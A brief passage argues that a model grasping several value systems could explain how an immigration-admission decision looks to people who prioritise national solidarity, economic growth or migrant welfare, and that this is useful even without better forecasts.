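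A government deciding how many immigrants to admit also has to choose which outcomes matter most. A model that understood several value systems could explain how the choice would look to people who put national solidarity, economic growth or the welfare of migrants first. That explanation would be useful even if the model's forecast were no more accurate than that of a model with only one value system.
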